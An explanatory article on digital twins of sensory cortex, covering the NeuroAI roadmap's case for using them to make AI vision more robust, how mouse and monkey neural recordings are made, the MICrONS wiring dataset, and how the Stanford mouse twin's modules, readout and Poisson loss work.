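# Digital twins of sensory cortex as proposed tools for AI safety

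## What a digital twin of sensory cortex is and why it was proposed for AI safety

A digital twin of sensory cortex is an artificial neural network that predicts how particular neurons in a living brain will respond to a picture, a video or a sound. For each recorded neuron, it outputs a number that represents how strongly the neuron should fire. To build a twin, neuroscientists show an animal thousands of images or hours of film, record its brain's responses, and train the network until its outputs match the recordings. They can then use the network to predict responses to images the animal never saw. In 2025, a group at Stanford and its collaborators built a twin from recordings of mice watching movie clips, and Stanford Medicine (2025) reported that it could predict the responses of tens of thousands of neurons to new videos and images.

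Most interest in twins comes from neuroscience, where an experiment on a model is far cheaper than one on an animal. Since 2024, some neuroscientists have also proposed twins as tools for AI safety, the field that tries to make AI systems helpful and keep them from doing harm. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a roadmap of over a hundred pages, argues roughly that brains see reliably in cases where AI systems are easily fooled, and that a twin gives researchers a copy of part of a brain that they can take apart. The dispute is mostly about whether that copy includes what makes the brain's vision reliable.

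### Neurons and visual areas

A neuron sends signals as brief electrical pulses, or spikes. In the simplest case, its response to an image is the number of spikes it fires shortly after the image appears. That number varies between showings of the same image, so a twin can at best predict the average. Each visual neuron has a receptive field, the region of the visual scene in which a change can alter its response.

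Visual signals first reach the cortex, the brain's outer layer, at the primary visual cortex, or V1. Each neuron there responds to a small part of the scene, called its receptive field, and many respond to edges at a particular angle. In monkeys and humans, the signals then pass through further areas, including V4, an intermediate stage where neurons respond to more complex features such as curves and textures. Neurons in inferior temporal cortex (IT), near the end of the pathway, respond to objects and faces, often wherever they appear in the scene. Mice also have a V1, but their later visual areas do not correspond neatly to V4 and IT.

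These one-line descriptions leave out a lot. V1 is among the best understood areas of the brain, yet the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field once estimated that nobody knew what 85% of it was doing, as Mineault and colleagues recall. A twin is appealing partly because its builders do not have to guess in advance what a neuron responds to.

### What counts as a twin

Mineault and colleagues define a sensory digital twin as a model that learns a function *f*(*i*(*t*)) → *s*(*t*), where *i*(*t*) is the stimulus at time *t* and *s*(*t*) is the list of neural responses. The model may also take the animal's eye position or pupil size as input, because these affect how the cortex responds. Researchers usually fit it to recordings of single neurons, either from scratch or starting from a network that already recognises images, and they score it on how well it predicts the responses. Most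 of this work is on vision, though the roadmap also cites twins for hearing in rats and ferrets and for the sense of body position in macaques.

Under this definition, the network's internal structure doesn't have to resemble the brain's wiring. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026), a study of mouse V1 twins, describes them as "not circuit-level mechanistic models of cortex". A twin also doesn't have to cover every cell in an area. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) built twins of macaque V1 and V4 and kept only the neurons whose average responses the model predicted with a correlation above 0.4. That left 438 neurons in V1 (84% of those recorded) and 205 in V4 (52%), so findings from the V4 twin concern roughly the more predictable half of the recorded neurons.

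The roadmap separates sensory twins from three other kinds of model that people often confuse with them:

- An embodied digital twin covers a whole animal, with its senses, cognition, movement, body and surroundings. One group trained a network to drive a simulated rat's body in imitation of real rats, and found activity inside the network that resembled activity in the rats' own control circuits.
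- A biophysically detailed model works from the bottom up. Its builders start from a map of which neurons connect to which, add the electrical behaviour of individual cells, and simulate the result.
- A foundation model of the brain is a large network that finds general-purpose representations of neural data, usually without human labels. The data can be anything from single neurons to brain scans. Since the term describes a method more than an object, such a model can be a component of any of the others.

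In practice, people use the term "digital twin" loosely. Stanford's *The Enigma Project* describes a "foundation model of the brain" with about a billion parameters. The model learns how an animal's neurons and behaviour relate to what it sees, so it does much of what a sensory twin does. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) uses the term for a planned model of the human brain, based on data that scientists will spend five years collecting. It notes that the plan's usefulness and feasibility are both open questions. Success with mouse V1 would be weak evidence that this plan will work.

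An ordinary image-recognition network is not a digital twin, even when it resembles the brain. In an interview with Weiler for *Building AI simulations of the human brain*, the Stanford neuroscientist Dan Yamins pointed out that good vision networks predict cortical responses surprisingly well with no training on brain data. Builders of digital twins try to close the remaining gap by fitting their models directly to brain recordings.

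### The case made in 2024

The roadmap's lead authors, Patrick Mineault, Niccolò Zanichelli and Joanne Peng, wrote it at the Amaranth Foundation, a philanthropic funder of neuroscience and longevity research. In the first version, dated 27 November 2024, they and their colleagues evaluated seven ways neuroscience might contribute to AI safety. A revised version has eight, and sensory twins come first in both versions.

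Co-author Andreas Tolias also builds digital twins. He helped lead the Stanford mouse work and is a co-founding director of the Enigma Project. The Simons Foundation's *Andreas Tolias, Ph.D* lists designing "inherently interpretable" AI among his aims. The roadmap is therefore partly a case for its authors' own line of research, though they are fairly candid about its weak points and raise several of the doubts below.

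Laid out as premises, the argument for sensory twins runs roughly like this:

1. Perception in current AI systems is brittle.
2. Perception in humans and other animals is robust.
3. A twin that predicts cortical responses well captures the representations (the patterns of activity that encode a stimulus) behind that robustness.
4. Researchers can inspect a twin, work out how it forms those representations, and build the same thing into AI systems.

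There is good evidence that AI systems are brittle. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a network get it wrong. Mineault and colleagues show a photograph of a chihuahua that a standard vision network confidently labels a microwave after a change too small for a person to notice. Attackers can find such changes without access to a network's internals. Researchers have found similar vulnerabilities in language models and in KataGo, a superhuman Go program. AI systems can also fail on out-of-distribution inputs, which differ in kind from the training data. For example, a self-driving car might meet a child running into the road at a broken traffic light in a snowstorm. Developers can add rare cases to the training data, but the number of combinations grows exponentially.

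The standard defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training, in which the network is trained on such examples. It helps, but according to the roadmap, the most robust networks as of 2024 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of tiny photographs, had needed about as much computation as GPT-3.5 and still lagged behind people.

The robustness of biological perception to adversarial examples is partly a matter of definition, even though perception seems obviously robust in everyday life. These images count as adversarial because they don't fool people, so other small changes might still fool a person or a monkey. Mineault and colleagues offer a reason to expect brains to do better than artificial networks. Some features of an image remain informative when conditions shift, but far more do not. A network trained only for accuracy on familiar data will tend to rely on these fragile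 features, while evolution has selected brains for coping with the real world. This makes the brain a sensible place to look for robustness, but it does not establish that the robustness arises in sensory cortex rather than in some later stage of processing.

The weakest step in the argument is from predicting responses to capturing robustness. Two networks can agree on nearly every ordinary photograph and still differ on altered ones, which are the images that matter here. Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had simply trained a network to imitate neural data at scale and then attacked it. The V4 twin in *Letting the neural code speak* takes its image features from a network that had already undergone adversarial training, and the researchers fitted only the final weights to the monkeys' neurons. If such a twin resisted attack, the reason might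 well be the adversarial training rather than anything learned from the brain.

The case for using twins for inspection is stronger, at least in terms of access. Researchers can measure every unit of a twin under any stimulus, whereas in a mammal's cortex they get noisy recordings from a sample of cells. They can also apply interpretability methods, which are used to explain what a unit or circuit in a network responds to or computes. In one well-known case, researchers found units in an image classifier that seemed to detect curves, tested them with drawn curves of varying angle and bend, and rebuilt the circuit with hand-set weights. The rebuilt circuit reproduced the main findings.

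Understanding the twin is not the same as understanding the cortex. "You can't explain one black box with another black box," the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick told The Brown Daily Herald (2026). Her Brown colleague Thomas Serre was more careful, saying that a model can predict neural responses very accurately and still use different mechanisms from the brain's. That may not matter to an engineer who only wants a robust vision system, but it matters a good deal to anyone who wants to learn how the brain achieves robustness.

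### Where twins fit among safety problems

Mineault and colleagues sort their proposals with a DeepMind scheme that divides technical safety into specification, robustness and assurance. Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini set out the scheme in the first post on DeepMind's safety research blog (Vika, 2018, *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*). Specification means defining what a system should do, so that it does what people mean and not merely what they wrote down. Robustness means coping with unexpected inputs, or at least failing gracefully. Assurance means being able to verify that a system is working as intended.

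The roadmap classifies sensory twins under robustness. It also makes a more modest claim that they could help with specification. An AI system that perceives the world differently from people may misread their instructions in unfamiliar situations, and a good model of human senses could help it anticipate how a person would perceive something. Interpretability falls under assurance and has a separate chapter in the roadmap. None of this bears directly on what goals a system pursues. *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, by two of the roadmap's co-authors, Marblestone and Payne, argues that maps of pieces of cortex are not enough to steer AI development, because the circuits that matter most for reward, self-control and social behaviour lie deeper in the brain.

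The idea has attracted some interest. Through its *Neurotechnology for Safe AI Grant*, the Foresight Institute invites projects that fine-tune AI models to match brain activity, and it mentions digital twin models among the advances that make this work feasible. Companies are interested for other reasons. Metamorphic, whose founding team includes people who worked on Enigma, is training foundation models on neural data to find new approaches to intelligence. If that works, it could advance AI capabilities at least as much as safety.

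### Three proposed uses

The most direct proposal is to make a vision system more robust by training it to match the twin's activity while it learns to label images correctly. A twin suits this better than raw recordings do because it averages out much of the noise. The method can work only if the brain's robustness shows up in how sensory neurons respond to ordinary images, which are the images in the recordings, and if the twin preserves that robustness. The resulting system also has to outperform adversarial training, since beating a network with no defences means little. Mineault and colleagues insist on this comparison and complain that most earlier studies avoided it. After running their own small simulations, they described the direct path as "rather narrow", though they remain hopeful that understanding the brain will inspire better algorithms.

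Twins might also provide a ground truth for interpretability methods. When researchers explain a unit inside a language model, they can check the explanation only against that same model. An explanation of a twin's output is also a prediction about a real cell, and an experimenter can return to the animal and test it. The roadmap's own suggestion is more modest. It would carry interpretability tools over to neuroscience, and to twins in particular, in the hope that some of the resulting discoveries help AI safety. Using twins to grade the tools asks for more:

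- The twin has to stay accurate on the strange images that such tools tend to generate.
- If an explanation concerns the twin's internal circuitry, and not just its output, that circuitry has to correspond to something in the cortex.
- A method that succeeds on visual neurons has to work on language models and agents too, and this may be the hardest condition to check.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends treating any mechanism found in a model as a hypothesis about the outside world that still needs its own empirical test.

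The remaining use is running experiments *in silico* (on a computer). In *Foundation models and digital twins of the brain*, Tolias says that twins allow "limitless" experiments of this kind, with the results checked in living animals. Neuroscientists have already used twins to study how visual neurons' selectivity changes with brain state, how these neurons combine local detail with context, and which changes to an image leave a given neuron's response the same. For AI safety, a researcher could screen millions of altered images on a twin, find the ones that disrupt its representations, and look for what the stable representations have in common.

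This requires the twin to be accurate on altered images, where it has had the least training. An experiment that switches off part of the network also requires that part to correspond to something real in the brain. The roadmap names the lack of recorded responses to adversarial images as a bottleneck and recommends collecting them in living animals. Until someone collects them for a given brain area, a twin's predictions about such images are extrapolations from ordinary ones.

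## How the brain recordings are made

A twin is trained on recordings of neurons, so the recording method affects which cells it covers, how precisely it tracks their activity over time and how noisy its training data are. Most mouse twins come from two-photon calcium imaging, in which a microscope films neurons that glow when active. Most monkey twins come from electrodes, which detect the neurons' electrical spikes directly. Imaging captures far more neurons at once than electrodes do, but gives a much poorer record of each one.

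### Two-photon calcium imaging

Calcium flows into a neuron whenever it fires. To detect this, neuroscientists breed mice whose neurons make GCaMP6s, a protein that fluoresces more brightly when it binds calcium. Wang, Fahey and colleagues used such mice to build the Stanford twin, described in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (2025). They opened a four-millimetre window in the skull above the visual cortex and gave each animal at least five days to recover. During a session, they held the mouse's head still under the microscope but let the animal walk on a treadmill. They played videos on a screen 15 centimetres from its left eye, while a camera recorded the eye's movements and pupil size.

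The microscope sweeps an infrared laser across the tissue. A single infrared photon carries too little energy to make GCaMP6s glow, so a molecule has to absorb two almost at once. This rarely happens except where the beam is focused. Nearly all the glow therefore comes from one tiny spot, and the microscope builds its picture spot by spot. Because tissue scatters the beam, Wang and colleagues raised the laser power with depth according to *P* = *P*₀e^(*z*/*L*), where *z* is the depth and *L* is 220 micrometres. They imaged four depths, down to about 0.4 millimetres, each one 6.3 times a second. Software then found the cell bodies and measured how each one's brightness changed. From those changes it estimated each cell's spiking, a step called deconvolution.

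The result is a slow, indirect trace of spiking. A spike lasts about a millisecond, but the glow takes on the order of a second to fade. At 6.3 scans a second, nearly five frames of a 30-frame-per-second video play between measurements of a cell. Deconvolution recovers some of the timing but can't reliably count single spikes.

Some of the noise also comes from the optics. Scattered light and stray glow from outside the focal spot contaminate the signal more at greater depths, so an apparent difference between layers of cortex may be an artefact. The rest is the brain's own variation from one showing to the next. Researchers can average this out by repeating a stimulus, but repeats leave less time for new stimuli, and they usually choose new stimuli. *AVM* (2025) reports that the Sensorium dataset, a common benchmark for mouse twins, has 5,000 training images and repeats only its 100 test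 images, ten times each. *Decoding spatial and semantic information from large-scale visual cortical activity* (2026) reports that in a film-based successor, one mouse with 7,863 recorded neurons saw 1,565 of its 1,602 training clips just once. A twin therefore learns mostly from single noisy responses, and its builders rely on the number of stimuli to make up for the noise.

Some imaging does not resolve single cells. The V4 twin in *Integrative characterization of the topography of V4 neural codes* (2025) was built from widefield imaging of three macaques, in which a camera captures the glow of a broad area of cortex at once. Each of the twin's outputs represents a patch 90 micrometres on a side. Such a twin can show what a patch of V4 responds to most strongly, but explaining one of its outputs does not predict what any particular neuron will do.

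### Electrodes

An electrode close to a neuron detects a brief change in voltage, called a spike, each time the neuron fires. The Neuropixels probe, first released in 2017, is a thin shank 10 millimetres long with hundreds of electrodes, and it can record hundreds of neurons at once in a small animal, according to Janelia's *New Neuropixels probes can record activity in large brains* (2023). It samples the voltage so often that researchers can time each spike to about a millisecond.

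Working out which neuron produced which spike is hard because each electrode picks up several neurons, and one neuron's spikes show up on several neighbouring electrodes. Spike-sorting software groups the spikes by shape and position, but it sometimes merges two cells into one or splits one into two. The Allen Institute for Neural Dynamics' *Multi-Neuropixels Electrophysiology* describes a pipeline in which quality measures and classifiers trained on human judgements then remove doubtful cells. To locate the cells, the institute's researchers coat the probe in dye and later trace its track through slices of the brain.

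Two-photon datasets contain far more neurons than electrode recordings do. *Structure is in the zoom* (2026) reanalyses public recordings, including two-photon datasets with 9,392 to 22,565 mouse neurons each. Its Neuropixels recordings contain 51 to 421 neurons per brain area, and its recordings from Utah arrays (small fixed grids of electrodes) contain 59 to 105 neurons in each monkey's V1. Other standard macaque datasets are about as small. *Cross-Species RSA Reveals Conserved Early Visual Alignment but Divergent Higher-Area Rankings* (2026) uses datasets with 102 neurons in V1, 88 in V4 and 168 in IT.

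| | Two-photon imaging in mice | Neuropixels |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Glow of a calcium-binding protein | Voltage changes from spikes |
| Neurons at once | About 8,000 to 22,500 | 51 to 421 per brain area in mice |
| Time resolution | About 6 scans a second in the Stanford work, with a glow that lingers | About a millisecond |
| Main errors | Scattered light, stray glow, uncertain spike counts | Spikes credited to the wrong neuron |
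| Session length | About an hour | Up to three or four hours |
| Cells covered | Only those that make the protein, down to about half a millimetre | Active cells of any type near the shank |

Monkeys are more relevant to the safety proposals than mice because their vision is much closer to human vision, but there is less data from them. Better probes may narrow this gap. In *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates*, Trautmann, Hesse, Stine and colleagues describe a version of the Neuropixels probe built for macaques, whose brains are too large for the original to cover well.

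### MICrONS: responses and wiring from one mouse

Neither technique shows how the recorded neurons connect. Francis Crick wrote in 1979 that it was no use asking for the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain together with the firing of all its neurons. The MICrONS project (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks), sponsored by the US intelligence research agency IARPA and the National Institutes of Health, aimed to come close to obtaining both. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes the result.

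The team operated on 31 mice, shortlisted eight and chose one. Researchers at Baylor College of Medicine imaged a block of that mouse's cortex where V1 meets three higher visual areas, in 14 scans over about a week. The mouse watched roughly 84 minutes of video during each scan. About 64 minutes were ten-second clips from films, sports footage and a virtual environment, and the rest were artificial patterns. Six of the clips appeared ten times in every scan so the researchers could check how reliably each neuron responded.

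Software picked out 115,372 cell bodies across the scans. Many were the same cell seen more than once, and the team estimates that they represent 75,909 different neurons, all of them excitatory, meaning they make the neurons they connect to more likely to fire. The researchers recorded these neurons in 14 batches, never all together, and the animal's alertness and the quality of the optics varied between batches. During one scan, the water under the microscope's lens ran out for about 20 minutes, and a later analysis excluded that scan.

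The mouse then went to the Allen Institute, where staff preserved the same block of tissue and cut it into 27,972 slices, each about 40 nanometres thick. Cutting took 12 days, and people watched in shifts around the clock so they could stop the machine before it ruined several slices in a row. Five electron microscopes photographed the slices for about six months and produced two petabytes of images. At Princeton, neural networks aligned the images, traced the cells and marked 524 million synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. Researchers checked a sample of 8,611 synapses by hand and estimated that 96% of the software's detections were real and that it had found 89% of the synapses present. The volume holds more than 200,000 cells and about four kilometres of axon, the thin fibre that carries a neuron's output, according to the Allen Institute's *Revealing the largest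 wiring diagram and functional map of the brain*.

To join the two halves of the dataset, the team had to find the same cells in both. They aligned the volumes using cell bodies and blood vessels, with an average error of 3.8 micrometres. Experts then matched 15,439 neurons by hand. Automatic methods matched about twice as many, but agreed with the experts only about 83% of the time. Agreement was higher when the team discarded doubtful matches.

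Much of the wiring still needs correcting. The software traces dendrites, the branches that receive input, very accurately, but it often breaks axons or joins them wrongly. Correcting one extensive axon takes 100 to 1,000 edits, and a full-time proofreader makes 400 to 600 a week. By September 2024 the project had made more than a million edits, yet only 1,433 neurons had proofread axons, and many of those axons were still incomplete. The circuit that researchers can rely on therefore has far fewer than half a billion synapses.

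Such pairings are rare partly because electron microscopy destroys the tissue, so researchers have to finish all their recordings first and then find the same cells again. They also can't use the wiring from another animal. In fruit flies, a cell type often consists of a few neurons that behave alike from one fly to the next, whereas a single type in a mammal includes huge numbers of cells that respond best to different stimuli. One earlier mouse study, which Bae and colleagues cite as a forerunner, traced a thousand synapses by hand and mapped the connections among 29 neurons.

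### Neurons with similar preferences connect more

The MICrONS data have already led to one fairly general finding about cortical wiring. Earlier studies had found that V1 neurons with similar responses are more likely to connect, but mostly within a single layer. Part of the reason could be that similar neurons sit close together, so their fibres meet more often, and synapses simply form wherever fibres meet.

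Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, tested this with 148 neurons with proofread axons and 4,811 of their targets. They compared each neuron's targets with two control groups: neurons whose dendrites came within five micrometres of its axon without forming a synapse, and neurons in the same region whose dendrites never came that close. They measured how alike two neurons were by correlating their responses to 250 video clips. The mouse never saw these clips, so the responses came from the twin fitted to it. The finding could therefore have been an artefact of the model, but it held up when they repeated the analysis with the mouse's recorded responses.

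Real targets resembled the source neuron more than the near misses did, and the near misses resembled it more than the other controls did. So axons tend to travel near the dendrites of similar neurons, and once there they form synapses with similar neurons more often than proximity explains. This was true within V1, within the higher areas, and in both directions between them. The twin also let the researchers separate what a neuron responds to from where in the scene it responds. Neurons that respond to nearby parts of the scene had fibres that ran alongside each other for longer, but for a given length of shared path, similarity in preferred features rather than location generally went with more synapses. In three of the four kinds of connection tested, the targets of a single neuron also resembled one another more than the tendency of similar pairs to connect would predict.

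The rule describes a weak tendency. Within V1, axons and dendrites formed only about one synapse for every millimetre they travelled together. The correlation between two neurons' similarity and the size of their synapse was 0.032, which is statistically significant but almost useless for predicting the size of any given synapse. Gaps in the traced axons probably make the effect look smaller than it is, because some real targets will have been counted as controls. All the data come from excitatory neurons in one mouse.

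Ding and colleagues looked for a possible function of this wiring by training a simple artificial network of 1,000 units to classify images. Similar units in the network also became more likely to connect, and deleting those connections reduced its accuracy more than deleting random connections of equal strength. The experiment did not test resistance to altered images, so whether this kind of wiring is related to robust vision remains unknown.

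### The Enigma Project and the growth of recording

Stanford's Enigma Project aims to collect far more data. Franke (2024) announced it in *Hiring at Stanford*, describing a twin that would capture the activity of individual brain cells and the behaviour it generates, including perception, motor planning, learning and reasoning. Franke also presented it as a resource for aligning AI models with "human-like neural representations". Here, alignment means that a model encodes the world roughly as a brain does, which is narrower than sharing people's goals.

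The Tolias group built its mouse twins from imaging data, but Enigma relies heavily on electrodes. In its hiring notice, the project asked for experience with large-scale electrode recordings and called experience with non-human primates "a big plus", which fits a plan to extend the work from mice to macaques. The project's billion-parameter models are transformers, the kind of network behind large language models, and the team has gone from 8 to 64 H100 GPUs, Nvidia chips for training AI, according to Stanford. That is a small cluster by commercial AI standards, but data seem to be the tighter constraint. Yamins told Weiler that moving from task-trained networks to models fitted directly to the brain requires "a lot more brain data".

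Less is public about Enigma's own data. Stanford's description lists the kinds of recording but gives no number of animals, neurons or hours. Patrick Mineault, quoted in Neurotech Futures' *Funding and Framing Impact in the Neuro Frontier* (2026), calls the data "the largest functional atlas ever collected" and credits new Neuropixels probes that increased throughput fourfold. Mineault wrote the NeuroAI roadmap with Tolias, among others, and he gives no figures for the atlas's size, so his remark is better read as a statement of ambition than as a measurement.

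The roadmap estimates that the number of neurons researchers can record at once doubles about every 5.2 years with electrodes and every 1.6 years with imaging. Over a decade, those rates would mean roughly four times as many neurons with electrodes and 75 times as many with imaging. If Enigma's fourfold gain in throughput means four times as many neurons recorded, one new generation of probes matched about ten years of growth at the electrode rate.

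A bigger microscope records more neurons, but a session still lasts about as long as before because mice lose attention and recordings become unstable. The extra data comes mainly from more cells responding to the same videos. To cover a wider range of visual stimuli, researchers have to record on more days or pool data from many animals. Wang and colleagues pooled more than 900 minutes of video responses from eight mice.

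### What the recordings leave out

Wang and colleagues and the MICrONS team both used mice that make GCaMP6s only in excitatory neurons, so MICrONS includes much of the wiring of inhibitory neurons but none of their activity. Inhibitory neurons suppress firing in their targets and, though a minority in the cortex, strongly influence other neurons. A twin can still capture this influence indirectly, through the responses of the cells they act on, but it has no inhibitory neurons that a researcher could switch off to see what changes. Electrodes do record some inhibitory neurons, though in far smaller numbers.

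The animals also do little during the recordings. Wang and colleagues note that their model covers only passive viewing and only parts of the visual system. A mouse with its head clamped can run and move its eyes, but it can't turn towards something to get a better look, and seeing correctly has no consequences for it. If part of the robustness of everyday vision comes from looking again, these recordings will mostly miss it.

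Two-photon imaging in these studies also reached only about half a millimetre deep, which covers most layers of mouse cortex but not the structures beneath. Probes can go deeper, but the datasets used for sensory twins concentrate on the cortex. They include almost nothing from the deeper circuits for reward and social behaviour that Marblestone and Payne consider most important for alignment.

The recordings also capture little learning. The MICrONS scans were made within about a week, in one young adult mouse that had no task to learn. Builders who pool sessions generally assume that each neuron's preferences stay fixed, and the resulting twin is a snapshot of a visual system that has already learned to see. Copying how the brain acquires robust vision would require recordings of the same neurons over weeks of learning, ideally starting when the animal first opens its eyes.

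## How a digital twin is built and trained

An hour of noisy recordings is far too little to fit a separate deep network to every neuron, so builders split the twin into two parts. A large core, shared by all the neurons, turns the stimulus into features. Each neuron also has its own small readout, which combines those features into a prediction of that neuron's response. Cadena, Denfield and colleagues (2019) point out in *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images* that neighbouring neurons receive input from the same earlier stages, and that many carry out essentially the same computation at different places in the scene. Recordings from all the neurons can therefore help train the same core.

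Wang and colleagues built their mouse twin on this plan and added two smaller modules. One corrects for where the eye is pointing, and the other tracks how active and alert the animal is. They trained all four modules together, so reducing the error in a predicted response could involve adjusting anything from a readout weight to the estimated angle of the eye.

### From the screen to the core

When a mouse moves its eyes, the same video frame falls on a different part of the retina. The screen is also flat and close to the eye, so a one-centimetre patch covers 3.8 degrees of the mouse's view at the nearest point but only 0.7 degrees in the farthest corner. The perspective module corrects for both effects with ray tracing, which follows lines of sight from the eye to the screen.

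The module treats the retina as a grid of points on a sphere, each with a line of sight pointing outwards. A tiny network uses the position of the pupil in the camera image to estimate how far the eye has rotated about each of three axes. The module turns every line of sight by those angles and works out where it meets the screen. If *l* is the direction of a line, *m*₀ the position of the screen's centre relative to the eye, and *n* the direction perpendicular to the screen, the line meets the screen at *l* × (*m*₀·*n*)/(*l*·*n*). The module then blends the four nearest pixels to get the brightness at that point. The result is an estimate of the image on the retina at that moment.

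The modulation module accounts for the animal's state, because visual neurons respond differently when a mouse runs or when its pupils widen, which is a sign of arousal. The module takes in running speed, pupil diameter and the rate at which the diameter is changing. It is a small long short-term memory network (LSTM), which carries information forward in time, so a burst of running can still affect predictions after it ends. At each time step it outputs eight numbers, and the model copies them to every position in the visual field because they describe the whole animal rather than one part of the scene. Anyone who runs the finished twin on a new video must also supply a running speed, a pupil size and an eye position.

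Most of the model's capacity is in the core, which has two stages. The first consists of convolutions, which slide small filters across the image and record how strongly each spot matches them. These filters are three-dimensional, covering a patch of the image over several video frames, so they can detect movement. The researchers shifted them in time to cover only present and past frames, since a brain cannot respond to a frame that has not appeared yet.

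The core's recurrent stage combines these visual features with the eight behavioural numbers and with its own state from the previous time step. It is also an LSTM, but one that keeps a separate memory for each position in the scene. It updates each stored value *C* by the rule

*C*(now) = *F* × *C*(before) + *I* × *G*

where *G* is new content computed from the current input. *F* and *I* are gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old value to keep and how much of the new content to add. Another gate controls how much of the stored value passes on to the output. The features at any moment can therefore depend on what the mouse saw earlier in the clip.

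The core outputs a stack of 512 feature maps, each showing roughly where in the scene one feature appears. During training, the model learns whichever features help predict the neurons' responses, rather than being given them in advance.

### From the features to a neuron

For each neuron, the readout has a position in the scene, a list of 512 weights and a single constant called the bias. That makes 515 numbers in all. The model looks up the 512 feature values at the neuron's position and calculates the predicted response as

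*r* = exp(*h*·*w* + *b*)

where *h* is the list of feature values, *w* the list of weights and *b* the bias. The product *h*·*w* means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. The exponential keeps the prediction above zero, as a firing rate has to be.

Suppose there were only three features, with values 2, 0.5 and 1, and that a neuron's weights for them were 1.2, −0.8 and 0.3. The weighted sum is 2.4 − 0.4 + 0.3 = 2.3. Without a bias, the prediction would be exp(2.3), or about 10. With a bias of −1.47, it is exp(0.83), or about 2.3. The negative weight means that the neuron fires less when the second feature is present.

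The readout uses only the few grid points nearest to its position, so if it starts in the wrong place, the training algorithm has no information about which way to move it. Wang and colleagues therefore drew the position at random at each training step from a normal distribution centred on the current best estimate. The distribution narrowed as training went on, and they used its centre as the final position.

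The readout is deliberately simple. *Generalization in data-driven models of primary visual cortex*, which tested whether a core trained on some animals works for others, describes the aim as putting all the nonlinear computation in the core. A more flexible readout could learn complicated features for its own neuron that would not benefit other neurons. A simple readout also makes neurons easy to compare, because their weights all apply to the same features. Wang and colleagues found that when a MICrONS cell appeared in more than one scan, its weights from different scans were more alike than the weights of cells close together. The weights must therefore reflect something lasting about the cell as well as noise from a particular session.

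### The loss

To train the model, the researchers needed a score for how wrong each prediction is. They used the Poisson loss,

*r* − *y* log *r*

where *r* is the predicted response, *y* is the recorded one and log is the natural logarithm. They added this up over all neurons and time steps. The formula comes from the Poisson distribution, a standard description of random counts. If the expected count is *r*, the negative logarithm of the probability of counting *y* events is *r* − *y* log *r* plus a term that does not depend on *r*. Minimising the loss therefore makes the recorded responses as probable as the model can make them.

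If the neuron in the example fired three times, the loss is 2.3 − 3 × log 2.3, or about −0.20. A perfect prediction of 3 would give about −0.30, the lowest possible loss for that count. A prediction of 4 would give −0.16, and a prediction of 10 would give 3.09. Only the differences between these values matter, so negative values are not a problem.

The training algorithm then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. For a readout weight, the slope of the loss is (*r* − *y*) times the feature's value. In the example, that is −0.7 × 2 = −1.4 for the first weight, so the algorithm raises it. The second feature has a value of only 0.5, so its weight rises a quarter as much. The algorithm also passes the error back through the readout to adjust the core. Because the errors for all the neurons adjust the same core, it keeps mostly features that help predict many neurons'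 responses.

The Poisson loss penalizes a miss of one spike less when the neuron fires more, whereas the more familiar squared error penalizes it equally at any firing level. Predicting 1 spike when the neuron fires twice raises the Poisson loss by 0.39 compared with a perfect prediction, while predicting 20 when it fires 21 times raises it by only 0.02. This suits neurons because their responses to the same stimulus vary more when they fire a lot, so a miss of one spike out of 21 is probably noise.

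The match to real data is only approximate because *y* in the mouse recordings is a deconvolved calcium signal, not a whole-number count. The team interpolated the signal to about 30 values a second to line it up with the video frames.

Training ran for about 100,000 steps, each using five 2.3-second stretches of recording. The researchers chose design settings on one group of mice and reported results from another, which guards against a design that works only for the mice used to develop it.

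### How much each part contributes

Wang and colleagues measured accuracy as normalized correlation, which is the correlation between predicted and recorded responses divided by the highest correlation possible given the noise. When they trained the model on single sessions from an earlier study, it was 25% to 46% more accurate than the previous best video model of mouse V1. It also predicted responses in three higher visual areas about as well as those in V1.

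They then removed or replaced parts of the model to see how much each one mattered:

| Change to the model | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Remove the perspective module | 2.3% |
| Remove the modulation module | 2.8% |
| Use filters that cover single frames instead of several | 0.88% |
| Train with squared error instead of the Poisson loss | 9.6% |

The choice of loss mattered more than any other design choice the researchers tested, but they attribute most of the improvement over earlier models to the much larger amount of training data.

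The small effect of the behaviour modules may partly reflect how accuracy is measured. The measure compares responses averaged over repeated showings of the same video. A mouse may run during one showing and sit still during the next, so averaging removes some of the effect of its behaviour. The modules could matter more for predicting responses to a single showing, which this test does not measure.

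The team also tried a recurrent stage with attention, the central mechanism in transformers. It performed about as well as the original with all the data, but worse with only four minutes of data. Two models with different internal mechanisms therefore fit the recordings about equally well, which is consistent with Thomas Serre's point that an accurate model may not work the way the brain does.

### Moving the core to a new mouse

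Wang and colleagues trained a single core on their pooled recordings from eight mice so that each new twin would not need its own large dataset. The recordings totaled 900 minutes and covered about 66,000 neurons in six visual areas. Bai (2025) reports in *AI models of the brain could serve as ‘digital twins’ in research* that the team used action films such as *Mad Max* because mice see movement better than detail.

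They then froze the core's weights and turned to four mice whose data had not been used to train it. For each new mouse, they fitted only the perspective module, the modulation module and the readouts. As a control, they trained all four modules from scratch on the same mouse's data. They did both with seven amounts of video, from 4 to 76 minutes, which made 56 models.

The frozen core roughly halved the recording time needed. Every new mouse's twin reached a median normalized correlation of 0.65 on natural videos it had not trained on with under 30 minutes of data, while the control models needed more than 60 minutes. The advantage also held for kinds of stimulus neither model had trained on.

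This is probably because freezing the core makes the remaining problem much easier. Training on the new recordings only has to fit the two small modules and 515 numbers for each neuron. The control models also have to learn how to extract useful features from video, using the same recordings.

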